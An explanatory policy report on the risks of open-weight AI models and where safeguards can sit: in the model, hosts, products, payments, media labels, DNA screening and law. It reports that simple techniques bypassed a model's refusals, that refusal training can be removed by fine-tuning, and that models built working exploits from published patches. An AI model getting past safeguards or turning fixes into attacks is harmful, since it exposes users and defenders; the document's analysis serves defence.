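Refusal training is often weak even before anyone tampers with it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar weakness in other open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes its tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Kimi K3.1 Pro later refused none of the institute's hacking tasks. Stronger refusal training would not have helped for long, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove it with further training.

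Filtering the training data lasts longer because a downloaded copy lacks the removed knowledge too, and *Deep Ignorance* found that restoring it takes far more retraining. For a developer that publishes its weights, filtering is probably the best safeguard that can be built into the model. It works much better for rare knowledge about pathogens than for hacking, where Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of the ability.

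After publishing a model, a developer also can't correct mistakes in the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic gave every Fable 5 user a better classifier within weeks of learning about a bypass. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi, but the old copies would still work.

### Six questions about added risk

Losing these safeguards matters only if the model helps attackers do something they could not already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for assessing this marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps, which amount to these questions:

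1. Who would misuse the model, and how?
2. How large is this risk already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that publishing the weights adds risk?
5. How hard would it be to defend against the added risk?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

Kapoor and colleagues apply the questions to two cases. They rate the marginal risk as low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerably higher for intimate images of real people made without their consent.

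In the software case, attackers in 2024 already had automated tools for finding flaws (question 2). Defenders had the same tools and could run the same open models on their own code (questions 3 and 5), and one fix protects everyone who installs it. There was little evidence that open models gave attackers much beyond the tools they already had (question 4).

The answers for intimate images are worse at almost every step. People could already fake these images with editing software, but an open image generator removes the need for skill and time. A company that hosts an image generator can refuse all requests for intimate images, and many do, but nobody can enforce that policy on a downloaded copy. The victim has no equivalent of a software patch and can only ask websites to take an image down, usually after other people have seen it.

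The framework is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different subsets of its questions under different assumptions, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. They also judged that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a low rating in 2024 partly reflected missing evidence.

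### Whether the low rating for hacking still holds

Much of that evidence now exists. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes an experiment on the patch gap, the time between a security fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Mozilla publishes fixes to its Firefox browser before it ships them to about 200 million users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. The attack took about $1,000 of computation. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

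This changes the answers to questions 3 and 5. Patching was the main reason to think defenders could keep up, but here the attacker learned where to look from the patch. Mozilla can respond by shipping fixes sooner, but many smaller projects have nobody available to do that at short notice.

The evidence on question 4 is also stronger. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the results of AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a simulated small company network. Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Each successful attack cost about $42. The network had no active defenders. Both experiments were tests, so they show more about what attackers could do than about what they have done.

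Question 2 has become harder to answer because the models attackers can already download keep improving. In Moonshot's own test, a rival open model was already slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at developing exploits, so releasing Kimi's weights may have added little to what attackers could do. But almost any developer can make this argument about almost any release. If ten successive open models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points over the last one, no single release would look decisive, but together they would raise it by 50 points. The increase from one model is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to release it, but a government deciding how to treat open models in general needs the total.

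The low rating therefore no longer holds for turning known flaws into attacks, at least for open models as a group. The rating is easier to defend for finding flaws, because older tools were already good at that, and for a single release that is only as capable as models people can already download.

### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. On November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which it matched on an index of general ability. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between.

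Several organisations have made similar estimates. Epoch AI bases its estimate on its general index, and one of its analysts estimated the lag for hacking separately (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For the American institute, CAISI, the table uses its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which matches GLM-5.2 to earlier closed models, and converts those matches into months.

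| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
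| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average gap in general ability was three months, so by that measure it has grown slightly. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since then.

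Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. All these estimates are based on released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models probably trail the best closed models by more than the table shows.

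### What the gap buys

If an open model will match a closed one in five months, the classifiers and access rules around the closed model cannot keep its abilities from attackers for much longer than that, but they can give defenders a head start. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations on June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it in AISI's tests, became downloadable 148 days later. During the earlier head start with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

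However, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Suppose a downloadable model matches the closed one after five months. If a software maintainer needs one month to get access to the closed model and two to find and repair the flaws, and its slowest customers take three months to update, those customers will be exposed for a month to attackers with an equally good model. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that get access early and can update quickly, and a small hospital usually can do neither.

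The head start also helps more against some harms than others. Five months is long enough to patch a browser but too short to prepare a population for a new pathogen, so a safeguard that only delays access to biological knowledge achieves much less. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, which leaves defenders little time to prepare even for hacking.

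### The argument for publishing weights

Open release gives defenders access without anyone's approval. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The argument has some force, since a researcher who works alone cannot apply for the highest tiers of hacking access at Anthropic or OpenAI. She can start using an open model today, and her client's code never leaves her own computers.

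The same privacy matters to law firms, hospitals and governments. They can also depend on a downloaded model, because no provider can change or withdraw it. When the American government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, an organisation running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected.

Mozilla is one of the strongest advocates of open models, even though its browser was the target in the patch-gap experiment. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Open models also keep prices down. In September, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost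 60% as much.

Outside scrutiny often requires the weights too. Researchers need to alter a model and observe the effects to study its internal signals or test whether unlearning removes knowledge. If only a few companies have capable models, those companies also decide what everyone else may use them for. Kapoor and colleagues count letting more people make such decisions among the main benefits of openness.

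### The argument against

One company's decision to publish a model's weights affects everyone, and nobody can reverse it. A developer that underestimates the danger of a hosted model can suspend it within hours, but attackers can keep using an open model they have downloaded. Later advances in fine-tuning or supporting software also make the old weights more useful to them.

Publishing a model also makes its misuse harder to observe. A company that hosts its model can detect misuse, ban the offender and publish what it learned, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. When criminals run a model on their own machines, investigators see only the attack and often cannot tell whether a model was involved. The marginal risk of open models will therefore be hard to measure even after harm has occurred, and the lack of recorded cases is poor evidence that the risk is low.

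Equal access to a model does not benefit everyone equally. A bank can use GLM-5.3 to search its own systems for flaws. But a village clinic that is two years behind on updates gains nothing from the model and becomes easier to attack, and an attacker needs only one such target.

Many of the benefits do not depend on publishing the newest model. The cassava farmers, the Māori broadcaster and the law firm with confidential files would do nearly as well with weights from a year ago. Outside scrutiny is also less complete than advocates suggest. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data details that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders can study these models but cannot check what their developers filtered out.

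The argument about older weights seems the most persuasive of these, because it changes the question from whether to publish to when. For common skills there is little reason to wait, since a fraudster can get his note about new bank details from any model of the past few years. For hacking, a delay of several months gives defenders time to fix the flaws the new model can find. For the most dangerous biology, a delay does not solve the problem, so a developer should be confident that the model lacks the knowledge before publishing it at all.

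### Hosts and sharing sites

The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights need about 160 gigabytes, which a powerful workstation can hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly 3 trillion weights need about 1.5 terabytes. Most people who use models that large will therefore rent them from a commercial host. Epoch AI, for example, tested several open models through the hosts Fireworks and Together.

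These hosts can run classifiers, keep records and check customers just as Anthropic does. Requiring them to do so for the most capable open models would restore much of the deployment layer for casual users, who mostly choose whatever is cheap and convenient. Determined attackers could still rent bare servers, where the provider does not see the prompts, or find a host in a country without such a requirement. The requirement would also remove some of the privacy that makes open models attractive, though organisations that run them on their own hardware would keep it.

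Sites where people share models are another point of control. Z.ai distributes GLM-5.3 through Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and republish the model for any purpose, so Z.ai has no grounds under the licence to object when someone publishes a copy with its refusals removed. Hugging Face can still set its own rules, remove such copies, or require users to identify themselves before downloading. Removal does not affect copies on other sites or private disks, so it is a weak defence against a well-organised criminal group. It should work better against intimate imagery, because many offenders lack the skill to alter an image model and rely on finding one that someone else has altered.

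### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. While one company holds the weights, a government can require a licence before the company sends them abroad, but after publication there is no single holder to license.

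Advanced chips are a more promising place for safeguards, since few companies make them and nobody can copy them like a file. Controls on chips, or on renting large numbers of them, could slow the training of the next open model and make it harder to run current ones at scale. These controls would do little to stop someone who needs only enough computing power for a few $42 attacks.

American controls on weights also don't bind foreign developers. The best open models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure the best American one is about three months behind them. A licence requirement would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor, but Moonshot could still publish Kimi's. Controls on closed models have the same problem. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the June order against Fable 5 was hard to sustain while comparable abilities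 remained available elsewhere. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Testing before release

A developer has the most control just before it publishes a model's weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for twelve days before it released the weights. Such delays let outsiders look for surprises, but maintainers need months to fix the flaws found with a new model.

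Testing only the finished model also understates the risk, because attackers can retrain it. Some developers therefore fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it and test that instead. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The altered copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it added at most slightly to what people could already do with other open models. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

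Such a study might need to anticipate large gains from further training, as the GLM models show. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had released in June, and all its gains came from post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit benchmarks. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on security tasks, yet it writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with enough money and skill could have attempted the same training with the June weights, so a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly understated what its publication made possible. Worst-case fine-tuning gives a better estimate, but only of what the developer's own team can achieve with its current methods and budget. A developer that cannot withdraw its model later should therefore publish only if the worst result its team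 can produce is still well below the level it considers unacceptable.

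## Safeguards in products and at the point of harm

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer choose who uses it. But a bank that builds on the model can still decide what its customers do with it, and a mail filter can still block a criminal's emails. These safeguards also work for hosted models. The organisations that run the safeguards usually don't help train the model, but they know far more than its developer about the people involved.

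### What a bank can see

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another company's hosted model. A customer logs in and writes that she has a new phone number and needs to pay her builder £9,000 today. The host receives only this message and the bank's instructions, and the request looks ordinary. The bank also has records showing that someone reset her password 20 minutes ago from an unfamiliar phone and that she has never paid a builder before, so it can reasonably suspect that a thief has taken over the account.

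The bank can use what it knows to limit the assistant in several ways:

| Limit | In the bank's assistant | What the bank knows and the developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | It can read balances but cannot change a phone number | Which customer has logged in |
| Topics | It answers questions about accounts, cards and loans | What the product is for |
| Volume | Each customer can send 40 messages a day | How much a typical customer asks |
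| Actions | It prepares payments, but the customer confirms them separately, and the first payment to a new payee waits a day | Past payees, familiar devices, recent password resets |

The limits on tools and actions do not depend on the model's judgement. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that a model can use a tool only by writing specially structured text that names it. The software around the model reads this text and runs the tool. The bank controls that software, so it can put its checks there. For example, the software can take the account number from the customer's login and ignore any number the model supplies. A thief who completely tricked the model could then see only the account he had logged in to. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

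Limits on topics also do little harm to legitimate users, though for a different reason. If someone asks a bank's assistant for a working exploit, answering has almost no benefit, because anyone with an honest reason can ask elsewhere. The bank can therefore refuse without estimating how likely the person is to be malicious.

This advantage shrinks as products become broader. The writing assistant in the fraud case is for writing business letters, so its maker cannot ban notes about bank details, but it can limit how many a new account may produce. The maker of a general programming assistant has a similar problem with exploits.

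### Monitoring that stays with the customer

Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests, so detecting it requires keeping records. When Anthropic began to retain data for 30 days with Fable 5, many firms in regulated industries found the model difficult to use. Banks and hospitals have rules about who may see their clients' information, and letting another company hold that data can require new contracts and notices to every client.

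Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, announced a way for Anthropic to monitor for misuse while the customer holds the data. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities. Alerts go straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

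The customer may be the better reviewer, for example when credentials are stolen. A thief with an employee's access key can send requests that each look normal. Automated monitoring may detect a change in the pattern, but only the customer can check whether its employee has changed projects or is on holiday.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to share more in an appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and reviews them manually, because the law requires it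 to report them.

Both announcements describe designs but give no detection rates. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to provide staff to review alerts, and that Anthropic has not said how long the monitoring window is. A large bank already has a security team that can investigate alerts at night, but a small clinic may leave them unread. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention until the new system was ready. During that time, it could not connect those customers' suspicious requests over time, which it had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

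### When the operator is the offender

All these controls protect a product from misuse by its users, and they work only if the firm running the product is honest. A criminal can open a developer account and build an application with no limits on topics or volume and nobody to read the alerts. The dating-app network in Anthropic's misuse report, which ran thousands of fake personas, was an operator of this kind.

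The host then has to rely on its own classifiers and account records. The difference between the two companies' systems could matter here, because OpenAI still receives a signal it can act on if the customer ignores an alert, while Anthropic describes its alerts as going directly to the customer. Direct alerts work well for a bank with a thief on its network, but badly if the customer is the criminal. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which customers are eligible. If the criminal runs an open-weight model on his own machines, there is no host either, and the remaining defences are at the target.

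### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort these defences by tracing harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards in and around the model act on the first two stages. Adaptation, in the paper's sense, takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the other three.

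Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. In the invoice fraud, a company could avoid some attempts by not publishing the names of its accounts staff. The mail filter and the clerk's phone call to the supplier are defences. If the company has already paid, the bank may be able to freeze the money, which is a remedy.

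The three kinds of measure multiply:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these three figures, the loss falls to $125,000. But if language models then let fraudsters make ten times as many attempts, it rises to $1.25 million, which is more than the original loss. These measures therefore have to improve as attacks become cheaper.

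Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help find measures and make no claims about how well particular ones work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on that. Effectiveness seems to vary a good deal between text, media, code and biology.

### Text: filters and payment checks

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list the defences they consider most effective against phishing. Mail systems scan for suspicious patterns, browsers warn about malicious websites, operating systems prevent unauthorised access, and employers train their staff. Most of these do not depend on recognising who or what wrote the message. A browser can block a fake login page no matter how well written the email linking to it is.

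These defences evolved over decades against human attackers, which is good evidence that they are useful but does not show how often they stop messages written by AI. Some will probably weaken. A filter that looks for the same wording in thousands of emails will catch less when a model writes each one differently, and staff can no longer rely on bad grammar as a warning. Signals that the writer does not control, such as the age of the sender's domain, should stay useful for longer.

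The fraudster's note is hard for a filter to catch because it contains no link or attachment. A check on the payment works better, since the fraud succeeds only if money reaches the wrong account. The clerk can call the supplier on a number the company already had, and the bank can compare the name on the account with the supplier's name. If a company receives 200 changes of bank details a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take about 33 hours a year. That is a modest amount of time to spend on preventing even one large theft, although every honest supplier has to wait a little longer.

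Now that software can copy voices, it matters who placed the call. Rescorla describes a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after hearing a clone of his business partner's voice, and a mother who paid $15,000 after a fake of her daughter said she was in legal trouble. Telephone networks can often use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate the number a call comes from, but people have no widely accepted way to prove who they are over the internet. Rescorla recommends wider use of call authentication and clearer warnings about unverified calls, but does not expect a complete solution.

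A parent frightened by a fake emergency has no set procedure to follow, unlike staff whose company requires one. Fraudsters often press people to act quickly and outside normal channels, so a bank's delay on a first payment to a new account may be the only check left. Such delays also hold up payments in real emergencies.

### Media: labels and advertising rules

A misleading video can cause harm as soon as someone believes it, unlike a payment, which either reaches the right account or does not. Platforms and viewers therefore want to know where a video came from before deciding how much to trust it.

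Detecting AI-made media from the file alone is unreliable. According to Rescorla, the best available detectors have extremely high error rates, and an attacker who can test a fake against a detector can keep changing it until it passes. Some companies put an invisible watermark in every image their generators produce. Watermarks help with casual users, but people have found ways to remove them, and someone who runs an open model can produce images without one.

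The alternative is to label authentic material. Under the leading standard, C2PA, a camera digitally signs a photograph when taking it. Any later change to the file breaks the signature, so each editing program has to add its own, which leaves a record from the camera to the viewer. An attacker gains nothing by removing this label, because the label makes the picture credible.

The weakness of C2PA labels is that few pictures have them. In July 2026, Rescorla wrote that iPhones did not add the labels, that of Google's phones only the newest did, and that no web browser displayed them. Messaging apps and social media sites often remove the labels. If fakes never carry a valid label, then a missing label multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1 / (1 − s), where s is the share of authentic pictures that carry one. When s is 5%, the factor is 1.05, so a missing label is almost no evidence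 that a picture is fake. When s is 95%, the factor is 20. Labels could therefore become very useful, but mostly once nearly everyone uses them, so early adopters have little incentive. Rescorla suggests that governments could start by labelling their own material.

Platforms can also require people who publish AI media to disclose it. This rule is easier to enforce against political advertisers than against anonymous propagandists, because a platform takes advertisers' money and can find out who they are. It can require a declaration before it runs an advertisement, and refuse further business from an advertiser that lies. Complaints and spot checks can expose some false declarations even if the platform can't reliably recognise AI footage. Disclosure rules have less effect on ordinary posts from accounts that are easy to replace.

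Intimate images made without consent do harm whether or not anyone believes they are real, so a label hardly helps and platforms have to remove them. Large platforms have good reasons to do so, but the results are mixed. Mr. Deepfakes, a site for such images, closed in 2025 after press coverage and a new American law, but Rescorla cites research suggesting that users moved elsewhere, so total activity did not fall. The usual tools for detecting child abuse images compare a picture with a database of known ones, so they can miss one that a model has just generated.

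### Code: the PHP emergency

Software has an advantage over media because a maintainer can remove the weakness itself. In October 2026, people had to do this quickly for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026, researchers at a group called Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks from two flaws that had been in the language for more than a decade. They reported the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, to the foundation that maintains PHP.

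*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts took place on October 17, four days before the fixes came out on October 21, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. The later activity fits the experiment on Firefox, in which a model used published fixes to work out how to attack people who had not installed them.

The damage was much smaller than many people had feared. On October 22, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. But on October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Even so, Whittaker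 concluded two days later that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

It is hard to say how much patching contributed to the low number of victims. The flaws were also harder to exploit than expected, according to the title of Constantin's article, and Japanese banks went offline, presumably as a precaution. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of victims could mean either that the defence was good or that the threat was exaggerated.

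The maintainers released fixes for four supported versions of PHP, but according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, version 8.1 and everything older received no official fix. Owners of sites running those older versions had to upgrade, which can break an old website, or find a fix elsewhere. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack route, so even careful owners had more work to do.

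The decision not to fix the bugs in 2024 may be the most important detail. Maintainers with little time have to choose which bugs to fix, and it is sensible to leave one that nobody can exploit. But as models get better at writing exploits, old bugs that seemed harmless can become dangerous without any change in the code. Many projects probably have a backlog of such bugs. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes PHP as the work of a small team. PHP is also typical of the software that Rescorla thinks governments should help first, because much of the world relies on it and no large company is responsible for it.

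AI can help defenders fix individual bugs, and it can also help them prevent whole classes of flaw by rewriting old software in a safer language. Such rewrites used to cost too much. Rescorla describes how developers used Anthropic's Fable to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. But nobody can carefully review that much new code so quickly, and Rescorla considers it an open question whether such rewrites make software more secure overall. Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead in the short run because they have similar tools and do not have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

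### Biology: screening DNA orders

Human vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed in a week, as a software flaw can, so defences against biological weapons concentrate on the materials needed to make them. Someone who has designed a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer still has to obtain it as physical DNA or RNA, usually from a company that makes sequences to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and check who the customer is, where they work and what they want the material for.

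The company sees the actual sequence and a delivery address, whereas the model may have received only a general question about virology. The company's check also works whether the customer got help from an AI system, a textbook or a colleague.

Screening is limited by its databases and may miss a sequence that differs enough from the known ones. Rescorla warns that AI might help attackers design variants that are harder to detect. Coverage is also incomplete: in July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that the law did not require screening and that some companies did not do it. Suppose that nine companies in ten screen, and that each catches 95% of dangerous orders. They would catch about 86% of dangerous orders from buyers who choose a company at random, but a determined buyer would look for one that does not screen. The companies that do not screen therefore weaken the defence by more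 than their market share suggests, which is a strong argument for a universal requirement.

Screening also covers only one step. The Frontier Model Forum lists safeguards for other steps, including checks on buyers of specialised equipment, vetting of staff in high-security laboratories and oversight of automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. AI developers can help by sharing what they learn about attempted misuse. They can also train their models not to help people evade screening, which SecureBio tested in GPT-6.2 Astra.

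Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on these physical obstacles when they argue for defending against biological weapons outside the model. Rescorla agrees that the defences will largely have to be physical, but offers evidence that the obstacles vary by type of weapon. Nuclear material is very hard to get, whereas many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are readily available, and the difficulty often lies in laboratory technique. There is already some evidence that models can answer questions about such techniques better than experts can. Controls on materials remain worthwhile, but if lack of skill was the obstacle and a model removes it, these controls do not replace it.

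### How far resilience can go

Narayanan and Kapoor make these defences part of a general policy of resilience. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes preparation before an attack and recovery afterwards. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, and argue that control should usually be as close to the user as possible. A developer cannot anticipate every setting in which people will use its model, whereas the bank in the earlier example has to understand only its own.

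The best argument for safeguards at the point of harm is that they do not depend on a single barrier. If a country relies on keeping a model secret, one theft or open release can defeat the policy. A patched server or a careful accounts department is just as useful after the release as before. Many of these measures would also be worth having if AI progress stopped tomorrow, because criminals committed invoice fraud and broke into websites long before language models existed.

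Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with limited exceptions, nonproliferation measures, including removing dual-use knowledge from models, make AI risks worse in the long run. The argument is convincing for hacking, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws in their own systems. It is much weaker for knowledge about making pathogens spread, which very few defenders need and which a developer can partly filter out with little effect on the model's other abilities.

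Many different organisations also have to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that attackers can adopt a new tool at once, while the organisations they attack adopt new defences slowly. They think schools, hospitals and small government agencies need help to test their systems, and that this will take legislation, public money and cooperation between agencies, which the American government has not been good at. Bernardi and colleagues note that effective measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely understood. Defenders have far less time when an open model trails the best closed ones by a few months.

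Another difficulty is that downstream defences burden people outside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the owner of a small website had to update PHP in October whether or not she had ever used a language model, and customers of the Japanese banks lost access to their accounts. Who should bear these burdens is a question for law, but any comparison with safeguards in the model should include them, because a downstream defence can look undemanding to a developer mainly when the burden falls on others.

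Such defences offer the least protection where a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose they stop 99.9% of attempts. This works very well against invoice fraud, because on average only one in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and a bank or insurer can often cover the loss. But ten attempts to start a pandemic would still carry about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, and no remedy could undo most of the harm. Better screening can reduce that chance further, but harm this severe also justifies reducing the number of people able to make an attempt, which safeguards in and around the model can do.

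## How laws assign responsibility among the layers

A bank, an email provider and a model's developer may each be able to stop the same fraud, but none of them has to unless a law or contract requires it. Lawmakers can attach that duty to the model, its developer, the service that hosts it, or its users.

### Four places to put a duty

Rules on use apply to the harmful act. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster writes the email himself or has a model write it. The law against fraud therefore places no burden on honest suppliers, and it still applies when an offender runs an open-weight model at home. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills in the US Congress, includes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit using AI to impersonate a real or imaginary individual with intent to defraud. But police usually learn of a fraud after the money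 has gone, and they struggle to reach a fraudster who works from another country.

Rules on models can take effect before any harm occurs. One model may serve millions of people, so a single test before release can prevent harm that would otherwise take thousands of investigations to punish. Regulators usually decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, which developers can measure but which is only a rough indicator of danger. GLM-5.3, for example, is much better at hacking than its predecessor but has the same base model, so both would fall on the same side of any threshold based on pre-training computation.

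Rules on developers cover a company's internal conduct as well as its releases. The developer knows what went into the training data and what its tests found, and it may use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone else sees it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test and involved at least one unreleased OpenAI model, so a rule that applied only at release might not have covered it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must therefore also address risky internal uses.

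Rules on hosts apply to the party that can see requests and suspend an account the same day. They can also cover open-weight models that people rent from a commercial service, regardless of who trained them. However, they require someone to monitor private conversations, and they do not affect a criminal who runs a model on his own hardware.

Much of the disagreement is about whether it is enough to act after the harm. Rules on use work reasonably well for fraud because a court can order a fraudster or a careless bank to repay stolen money. The best reason for placing some duties on developers in advance is that courts cannot undo a harm like a pandemic.

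### The least-cost avoider

In his work on accident law around 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could prevent a loss, the law should put the cost on the one that can prevent it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

In the invoice fraud example, suppose a company receives 200 changes of bank details a year, and that without safeguards 1 in 2,000 would lead to the theft of $50,000. The company would expect 0.1 thefts a year, or an average annual loss of $5,000. These figures are invented, as are the costs and success rates below. The costs include working time at $40 an hour.

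| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost | Thefts prevented | Cost per theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The model refuses to write about new bank details, so honest suppliers spend ten minutes writing each note | $1,333 | 5% | About $267,000 |
| Writing-assistant firm | Flags accounts that write such notes for several suppliers | $20 | 10% | $2,000 |
| Bank | Compares the account holder's name with the supplier's | $40 | 60% | About $670 |
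| Clerk's employer | Telephones every supplier for ten minutes | $1,333 | 90% | About $14,800 |

Refusing and telephoning take the same amount of honest people's time, but telephoning is harder to evade, because a fraudster whom one model refuses can write the note himself but cannot answer the real supplier's phone. The bank is the least-cost avoider on these figures. Its check would still miss 0.04 thefts a year, and the clerk's calls would stop nine in ten of those at about $37,000 per theft stopped, which is less than the $50,000 at stake. The least-cost-avoider principle can therefore justify a second duty if it is worth its cost for the cases the first one misses.

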